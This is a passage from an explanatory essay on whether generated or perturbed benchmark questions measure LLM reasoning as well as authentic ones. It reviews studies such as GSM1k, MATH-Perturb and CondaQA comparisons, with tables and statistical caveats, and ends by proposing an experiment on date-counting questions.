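Nobody can run the same audit on the original questions, because they are unavailable. The published examples suggest that ambiguity doesn't explain all the mistakes. Liam's question is about what he should pay now and gives the current prices, so last year's prices are irrelevant and o1-preview's answer was wrong.

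Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved questions in which the right approach was to ignore the extra clause. This should have made the convention clear, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. For these small models, at least, the problem seems to go beyond a reasonable misunderstanding. The best way to find out whether the wording is at fault would be to give the questions with the extra clause to people who have not seen the answer key, and see whether they also subtract the small kiwis.

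### New questions instead of new numbers

A template can only vary a question that already exists. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) uses new questions to test whether models had learned grade-school mathematics or only GSM8K. Human writers composed the 1,205 questions, called *GSM1k*, in the style of GSM8K without help from language models.

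The researchers tried to make the two sets equally hard. Writers saw three GSM8K questions and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other workers solved each new question without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded the question if the two answers differed. They then selected questions so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which largely prevents larger numbers from making the new set harder.

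People could hardly tell the new questions from GSM8K's. When shown four GSM8K questions and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 workers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions and 4.36 new ones. Two language models were trained only on data from before GSM8K's release, so they could not have memorised it. They also did about equally well on both sets, though they solved few questions in either.

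Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions. Almost all the Phi and Mistral models scored lower, while the scores of the strongest models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fell little or not at all. Models whose scores fell could still solve many of the new questions. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of them.

These falls are better evidence than falls of the same size on GSM-Symbolic, because the questions are separate problems rather than variants of 100 templates. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between its scores on the two full sets has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A fall of 8 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall of 2 points could be.

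The GSM1k questions may have been slightly easier, since about a third of the candidates were dropped when second solvers disagreed with the answer, and these probably included some hard ones. GSM8K still contains faulty questions. Both differences would raise scores on GSM1k relative to GSM8K, so the comparison may understate how much some models depended on having seen GSM8K.

To test whether memorisation caused the falls, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Accuracy tended to fall more for models that assigned the questions a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

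There were clear exceptions. Two versions of Mixtral 8x22B assigned the benchmark text the lowest and highest probabilities of any models, yet their accuracy fell by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained on synthetic solution steps, had one of the largest falls although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. It may have learned the benchmark's solution patterns without seeing its questions. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by training on similar questions or by choosing the version that scores highest on it. Removing copies of test questions from the training data would not prevent either.

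### Edits that change the solution

A model that has learned a method without learning when it applies can still correctly answer questions with new numbers, or new questions of the same kind. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by editing 279 of the hardest competition problems in MATH in two ways. A simple edit changes the answer, but the same method still works. A hard edit changes about as little text, but the original method no longer works.

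The task in one problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in a random order, and the first must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also speak second, which has a probability of 1/3, so the answer is 1/36. In some of its attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlooked the order and answered 1/12.

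Twelve doctoral students made the edits, and a second person checked each answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that five of the 18 tested models answered correctly without tools.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
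| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

o1-mini did as well after simple edits as before, so it had not just memorised the answers. MetaMath 13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, is a much clearer case of memorisation. MATH has a training part, which developers may use freely, and a test part. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training part but only 5.2% of those from the test part. After simple edits, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared as soon as the details changed.

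Falls in accuracy after hard edits are more difficult to interpret, because Huang and colleagues designed these edits to make the problems harder. A model with no memory of the originals would probably do worse on the edited problems too. To estimate the role of habit, the researchers read 20 mistakes from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying the old method or answering the old question. These estimates are rough because the samples are small. The 95% interval for o1-mini runs from about 19% to 64%.

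They also showed the models the original problem and its solution before the edited one. This helped nearly all the models on problems with simple edits. On problems with hard edits, it helped in some cases and misled the models in others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. Some of these changes could be chance differences between attempts, but a familiar solution can evidently mislead a model when the method no longer applies.

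A better control would be a set of new problems that are as hard as the edited ones but don't resemble any well-known problem. If models did equally well on both sets, the difficulty of the edits would explain the fall. If they did worse on the edited problems, the familiar originals must have misled them.

### Telling the explanations apart

A fall in accuracy can have more than one cause. Phi-2's fall of 20 points on GSM-Symbolic is too large to be chance, and it disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic. But Phi-2 also lost 6% on GSM1k, where the answers were no larger than in GSM8K. The model probably had trouble with larger numbers and also benefited from familiarity with GSM8K. Either comparison alone would have shown only one of these causes.

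| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Write new questions that match the old ones in steps, number size and difficulty for people | The model does worse on the new questions, but people don't |
| Harder numbers | Match the digit load, or let a computer do the arithmetic | The fall shrinks or disappears |
| Ambiguity | Have people solve the changed questions without seeing the answer key | People give the same "wrong" answers as the model |
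| Chance | Resample whole templates and correct for the number of models tested | The range of plausible changes includes zero |
| Weak reasoning | Use clear questions with easy numbers and no familiar original, and read the model's steps | The model still chooses the wrong steps |

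## Testing whether generated questions can replace authentic ones

GSM1k's questions were meant to be as hard as GSM8K's so that scores on the two could be compared. A builder who wants to replace authentic questions with generated ones also has to compare their difficulty, along with other properties. Four tests are useful for this, and all of them assume that the builder has already audited both answer keys and checked both sets for shortcuts.

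| Test | What the builder asks |
|---|---|
| Equal difficulty | Do the same models and people get the same share of each set right? |
| Same ranking | Do both sets put the models in the same order? |
| Lasting separation | Do both sets still tell the best models apart as models improve? |
| Prediction | Do both sets predict equally well how models do on other tasks that need the skill? |

Generated questions can rank some models in the same order as authentic questions do, yet barely distinguish stronger ones. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on authentic questions and 75%, 85% and 95% on generated ones. The generated questions are easier but rank the models the same way, which is enough for someone choosing among those three. Two stronger models released a year later might score 88% and 94% on the authentic questions but 98% and 99% on the generated ones, so the gap between them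 shrinks from six points to one.

Most published comparisons concern LLM-written questions, and their results may not hold for templates, which have different faults.

### Are LLM-written questions easier?

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading benchmarks that crowd workers had originally written. One benchmark, CondaQA, tests reasoning about negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. The benchmark repeats the question with edited versions of the passage, including one in which the fire also destroys the guitar. The other benchmark, DROP, tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting figures in a passage.

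The instructions written for crowd workers produced few valid questions, so Gill and colleagues wrote prompts from scratch. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote eight questions per passage, and the researchers kept the first one that passed a series of automatic filters. One of the researchers judged that 72.8% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid, meaning that they followed the original guidelines.

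Next, 16 language-technology researchers compared LLM-written and human-written material, shown in random order. The table shows the percentage they rated valid. A paraphrase edit rewords the negation, a scope edit changes what the passage negates, an affirmative edit removes the negation, and a compositional edit adds a reasoning step to the question.

| Material | LLM-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
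| CondaQA questions | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| CondaQA scope edits | 64.5 | 61.3 |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| DROP questions | 81.2 | 78.1 |
| DROP compositional edits | 78.1 | 84.4 |

The percentages imply 31 CondaQA questions and 32 DROP questions of each kind, so raters judged two more LLM-written questions valid on CondaQA and one more on DROP. There are too few ratings to show that the LLM-written questions are more valid, but there is no sign that they are less valid.

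Gill and colleagues then tested five models on both versions. For CondaQA, the table gives accuracy and the percentage of bundles in which a model answered the question correctly for all four passages. For DROP, it gives F1.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy, human | CondaQA accuracy, LLM | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, LLM | DROP F1, human | DROP F1, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
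| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

Every model scored higher on the LLM-written questions in both CondaQA accuracy and DROP F1. But Llama got far fewer whole CondaQA bundles right on the LLM-written version, and Qwen lost a point on the same measure. Gill and colleagues name Llama as the exception because of its drop. They conclude that LLM-written benchmarks can be valid but are generally easier.

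The DROP result looks strongest, but Gill and colleagues point out a weakness in it. Their human-written sample consisted of questions that other researchers had chosen for editing, and these were unusually hard. On 1,000 questions from DROP's ordinary test set, GPT-4o scored 83.1, almost the same as its 84.8 on the LLM-written questions. The LLM-written questions were therefore easier than the human-written sample, but perhaps no easier than DROP as a whole. DROP's writers also had to write questions that an early reading model couldn't answer, whereas GPT-4 Turbo did not.

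CondaQA is a fairer comparison, because the models' scores on the human-written sample are close to their scores on the full set. But the samples are small, with 59 LLM-written questions for accuracy and 44 for whole bundles. With about 60 questions in each version, the difference between one model's two scores has a standard error of nearly 8 points. GPT-4o's gain of 14.3 points is just short of significant at the 95% level, and the five models gain about 7 points on average. Averaging over models doesn't reduce the uncertainty much, because they all answered the same questions.

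The two versions also went through different checks. Gill and colleagues kept an LLM-written question only if a researcher had found it valid and at least two of three annotators gave the same answer. The human-written questions did not go through this second screening, so more of them may be ambiguous, which would make them harder without requiring more reasoning. Applying the same screening to both versions would show how much of the difference remains.

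Models may also score higher on questions written by a model from their own family. On whole CondaQA bundles, the three OpenAI models gained 6 to 10.5 points on questions written by an OpenAI model, while Llama and Qwen lost points. But this pattern does not appear on DROP, and with only 44 bundles, Llama's 15-point loss could be due to chance.

### Do generated questions rank models the same way?

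Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings of n models are:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the five models on CondaQA's human-written questions but the highest on the LLM-written ones, and the rank correlation (ρ) between the two sets of scores is −0.3. On DROP, the models rank in the same order by F1 on both sets, so ρ is 1. Gill and colleagues conclude from CondaQA that LLM-written benchmarks can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. That caution is sensible, but neither correlation is strong evidence. The models' scores on the LLM-written CondaQA questions are within 8 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 5 points, so a new sample of human-written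 questions might also have reordered the models.

A fair comparison therefore needs to account for how consistent the results from a single set of questions are. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) uses the term concurrence for the correlation between models' scores on two datasets. It treats a dataset's concurrence with itself, measured across repeated training runs, as the upper limit for its concurrence with any other dataset. Rankings on the same benchmark can also differ when different groups run it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its model rankings with those of HELM, another evaluation project. On ten benchmarks that both had used, the average rank correlation was 0.74 after excluding four whose rankings were sensitive to formatting. Only three models appeared in both projects, so the figure is rough.

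In a larger comparison, *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) took 100 passages from each of 12 existing question sets. They had a language model pick topics in each passage and write a question and answer for each topic. They then tested 13 models on the new questions and on the original human-written ones, without showing the models the passages in either case.

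They measured agreement in two ways. The accuracy correlation compares scores for every combination of model and dataset, and the rank correlation compares the order of the 13 models. The table shows both correlations for some of the question writers. The ensemble mixes questions from five models.

| Question writer | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Accuracy correlation, open-ended | Rank correlation, open-ended |
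|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The best question-writing models came close to reproducing the ranking from human-written questions, but others did badly, and stronger models did not always write better questions. GPT-4.1-mini's multiple-choice questions were so easy that all the models scored near 100%. Majurski and Matuszek report that their findings are the same for both formats, but the ensemble's rank correlation is 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and only 0.61 for open-ended ones. With 13 models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 0.97 for multiple-choice questions and 0.1 to 0.9 for open-ended ones.

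The 13 models also range from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, so almost any sensible test would put them in roughly the right order. A company choosing between two leading models needs a much finer comparison, and Majurski and Matuszek say their method isn't yet suitable for the most capable models.

A language model had reworded most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and had written the wrong options for the multiple-choice version. In the main results, that model was Llama 4 Maverick, which also generated the best multiple-choice questions. Its style may have made the human-written and generated sets more alike, although using other models for the rewording changed the results very little.

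Many of the questions test knowledge more than reasoning. One is about the year in which French ships successfully defended the fortress of Louisbourg. A model that isn't given the passage has to recall the answer or guess, so agreement on such questions is weak evidence about whether LLM-written questions can replace authentic ones in a test of reasoning.

Majurski and Matuszek also recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark, by having a model write questions from free textbooks. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83, even though they had not matched the topics. They checked 120 of the new questions by hand and found 111 completely correct. That implies an error rate of 7.5% (95% interval about 4% to 14%), which is too high for comparing models whose scores differ by only a few points.

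Their longest questions tended to be the easiest, probably because they gave away part of the answer. In CondaQA, by contrast, the LLM-written questions were shorter than the human-written ones, averaging 18 words to their 27, and were also easier. Benchmark builders therefore can't make two sets of questions equally difficult just by making them the same length.

Program-generated questions have had mixed results too. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) compared how benchmarks rank different model designs. Rankings on the bAbI tasks agreed poorly with those on human-written reading benchmarks. Rankings on program-generated questions that ask for a missing word agreed well, as did those on a synthetic benchmark built to require richer reasoning.

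The same study also built a benchmark with no linguistic structure and no complex reasoning. For models without earlier training on general text, its rankings still agreed closely with those from the human-written benchmarks. Two sets of questions can therefore rank models alike without testing the same skill, perhaps because better-designed models do better on both. Disagreement between rankings is more informative than agreement, because two large sets that rank the same models differently must differ in something that affects the models' performance.

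### The same tasks in code and in words

In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) asked whether program-generated questions about short computer programs can replace reasoning problems in ordinary language. In one kind of problem, people exchange goods, and the model has to work out how many items somebody has at the end. If Ann starts with five apples and gives two to Bob, the code version sets a variable to 5 and subtracts 2. The model has to trace the program without running it.

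La Malfa and colleagues built five such pairs of tasks and varied their difficulty, for example by using 10 to 50 exchanges. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 90 problems at each level. On the basic exchange task, accuracy fell similarly in both versions as the number of exchanges grew. Accuracy in the two versions also moved together when models had to follow several quantities at once. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that code is in many cases a good substitute and much easier to produce.

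But a correlation across difficulty levels is easy to obtain. Suppose that as the number of steps rises, a model's accuracy is 95%, 85%, 70%, 50% and 30% on one task, and 60%, 50%, 40%, 25% and 15% on another. The correlation is above 0.99, although the scores differ by up to 35 points. Scores on any two tasks that get harder with length will correlate in a similar way. With only three models, the study also can't show whether the two versions would rank models the same way.

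Some results were exceptions even by this standard. When only some of the steps mattered to the answer, GPT-4o did well on short programs but its accuracy dropped to zero on longer ones, and Llama always did better on code than on words. On sorting tasks, GPT-4 and GPT-4o unexpectedly did better on code than on words as the problems got harder.

A related experiment by La Malfa and colleagues suggests why. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to trace sorting programs on lists of up to 40 numbers. On long lists, it stopped tracing the program and wrote out the numbers in order. The answer was often right, but the model had not done the step-by-step work that the question was meant to test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on famous programs, such as one that computes the Fibonacci sequence, but did much worse when a small change made the program compute something else.

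The language problems also follow patterns, since each describes a series of similar exchanges or a group of objects to rank. The study therefore compares one kind of generated question with another. It supports replacing generated language problems with code for some tasks, but provides little evidence on replacing questions that people wrote one at a time.

### How long questions keep separating models

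If generated questions are easier, models will reach near-maximum scores on them sooner. Akhtar and colleagues looked for this pattern with their saturation index, which is close to 1 when the scores of the best and fifth-best models are too similar to tell apart. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7. Saturation did not differ significantly between the 14 templated benchmarks and the 46 others (p = 0.10).

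The result is too weak to establish that one kind lasts longer than the other, but it doesn't rule out a difference.

The comparison is imprecise because one group has only 14 benchmarks and the other has 46. If about 48% of each group is saturated, the difference between their saturation rates has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a 95% interval would extend about 30 points in each direction. Even if templated benchmarks were 25 points more likely to be saturated, a study of this size would find a significant difference only a little over a third of the time.

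To show that the two kinds are practically equal, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference they consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 10 points, they would need about 190 benchmarks of each kind even if the observed difference were zero.

Akhtar and colleagues' category is also broader than template-generated questions. They classified benchmarks by whether the prompts share a fixed structure, such as "What is the capital of…?", regardless of how the builder produced them. A person could have written such questions by hand, and a program could have produced questions with more varied wording.

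When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five, although this trend was not significant on its own. They think developers gradually tune their models to benchmarks that don't change. But older benchmarks were also written to challenge weaker models, which would produce the same trend without any tuning.

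Size was the other consistent predictor of saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index is lower on a larger test for the same gap between two models.

Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, possibly because experts write harder questions. Some, such as the puzzle collection ARC-AGI, still separated the best models after years of use. Crowd-sourced benchmarks were more saturated but also older. Fully synthetic ones had low saturation but were recent, so it is too early to say whether that will last. A builder who compares a new generated benchmark with an old authentic one could easily mistake an effect of age for an effect of how the questions were made.

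Generating new questions of the same difficulty protects against leaked answers, but it won't necessarily make models easier to tell apart by their scores. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, yet its top five models scored within 1.1 points of one another, at about 79%, and its saturation index was 0.99.

One advantage of templates is that a builder can make the questions harder, for example by adding events to the TRACE puzzles. Harder puzzles may separate the best models again, but they are longer, so the builder has to check that they still rank models in the same order as authentic questions do.

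### Predicting performance on other tasks

A benchmark is most useful if its scores predict how models will do on tasks outside it, a property called criterion validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested the criterion validity of commonsense reasoning benchmarks. Its method would also work for comparing generated questions with authentic ones, though the paper did not do this.

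Researchers tested 23 models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks. In WinoGrande, for example, models identify whom or what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and in HellaSwag they choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The researchers also tested the models on a revised version of each benchmark, with unsuitable items removed or the questions paraphrased. The models then did eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and predicting what a character with a false belief will do.

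Commonsense benchmark scores predicted performance well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. WinoGrande scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task. But models with better commonsense scores sometimes did worse on a test of understanding what speakers imply. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a commonsense benchmark and another task, so the benchmark's top model would often have been a poor choice for the other task.

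A high correlation can arise because larger models are generally better. To check this, Gevers and Daelemans controlled for each model's size, its family and its scores on three tests of other abilities, such as grammar and mathematics. None of the correlations remained significant. But with 23 models and this many controls, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or higher to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests, so the study could have missed moderate correlations.

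They also tried to predict the scores of models from a family that they had not used to fit the prediction method. They first used only the models' size and scores on the other three tests, then added the commonsense scores. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a prediction explains, and it is negative if the prediction does worse than guessing the average for every model. On the false-belief task, R² for accuracy rose from −0.28 to 0.48. On TRIP, which tests whether a model can follow physical changes through a story, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The gains on other tasks were smaller or depended on the measure, and predictions for sarcasm were worse than guessing the average.

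The commonsense scores therefore contain some information beyond general ability, but only for a few tasks. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that the false-belief task and TRIP resemble the benchmarks in form, since all of them involve choosing the option that fits a described situation. If so, the link between performance on the benchmarks and on these two tasks may partly reflect skill with that kind of question.

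The revised benchmarks predicted the other tasks no better than the originals did, and most ranked the models similarly. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, whose correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35. Rewording questions can evidently change what their scores predict, which matters for generated questions because many benchmark builders have a language model reword them for variety.

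Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations between abilities and the tasks that measure them. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. In a network for human reasoning, for example, reasoning ability should correlate with working memory but be largely independent of emotional intelligence.

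Freiesleben prefers this approach to two alternatives. Under the first, a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. That is hard to establish for a language model, because researchers have so far traced only fairly narrow behaviours to particular internal mechanisms. Under the second, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a given use of the scores, but this helps little in defining an ability as complex as reasoning.

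According to Freiesleben, researchers should set out the network before writing any questions. They should then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence or drawing a conclusion from premises, and combine the results into a score for reasoning. Finally, they should check whether the score relates to other abilities as the network predicts. This check is easier with language models than with people, because the same model can take hundreds of tests.

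Scores on generated questions should correlate with other skills about as strongly as scores on authentic questions do. This is a stricter standard than agreement between the two sets of scores. Suppose scores on authentic date questions have a correlation of 0.7 with success at scheduling meetings and 0.5 with arithmetic. If the generated questions have correlations of 0.3 and 0.9 instead, they mostly measure arithmetic. They could still rank models much like the authentic questions do, because models that are good at arithmetic tend to be good at scheduling too.

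The network comes from research on people, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in language models. Freiesleben accepts that the network may therefore need revision but defends it as a starting point, because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

It is harder to know what to do when the scores don't fit the network, because the benchmark may be bad or the network may be wrong. The commonsense results are an example. Gevers and Daelemans expected benchmarks of social reasoning to predict social tasks best, and benchmarks of physical reasoning to predict physical tasks best. But overall, the matching pairs were less closely related than the mismatched pairs.

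Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since builders have only begun to adopt the standards of psychological testing. But if researchers discard every benchmark that contradicts the network, they cannot discover that the network is wrong. Testing several independently built benchmarks for each ability would help, because if they agree with one another and still contradict the network, the error is more likely to be in the network.

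### A direct experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested the same models on template-generated and authentic questions for one skill while controlling for other differences. The closest is the comparison of bAbI with human-written reading benchmarks, but bAbI and those benchmarks also test different skills.

Counting time between dates would be a suitable skill to test, because people often ask questions that require it and a program can compute the answers. A researcher could collect 1,000 questions that people had asked for their own purposes, about hotel stays, notice periods or courses of medicine. Someone who had not seen these questions would write 1,000 templates and generate one question from each, since further variants of a template add little information. Both sets would have the same mix of date ranges, numbers of steps and counting rules, and would state the same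 kinds of facts.

A third set would consist of the authentic questions with only the dates changed. If models scored about the same on it as on the authentic set, but higher on the ordinary templates, the difference would have to come from the wording or the situations, not the dates. Builders could then keep the convenience of templates by making them from authentic questions.

The same people would check all three sets under the same rules, without knowing where each question came from. This would avoid the uneven screening in the CondaQA comparison. Another group would answer a sample from each set to test whether the questions are equally hard for people.

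To compare difficulty, the researcher might decide in advance that an accuracy gap of up to 5 points between the two sets doesn't matter. With 1,000 questions in each set and a model that scores about 80%, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 3.5 points in each direction, so the researcher could confirm that a small gap lies within the limit. With 400 questions in each set, the interval would extend about 5.5 points, and even identical scores wouldn't rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

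The ranking test would need about 30 models from several families, including some of similar strength. The researcher would split each set of questions in half at random. If the model rankings from the two authentic halves had a correlation of 0.85, a correlation of 0.83 between the rankings from an authentic half and a template half would be nearly as good as possible. A correlation of 0.6 would suggest that the templates measure something partly different.

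To test whether each set keeps separating the best models over time, the researcher would keep the questions private, run them again on the leading models a year or two later, and compare the gaps between the best models' scores on each set. All the sets would be the same age and size, so neither age nor size could explain a difference.

To test prediction, the models could manage bookings in a simulated calendar, where a wrong count leaves a guest without a room for the last night. The researcher would measure how well scores on each set of questions predict the number of booking errors, beyond what a general measure of ability predicts. This would be the least precise part of the experiment, because each model is one data point and a sample of 30 can reveal only large differences between the sets.
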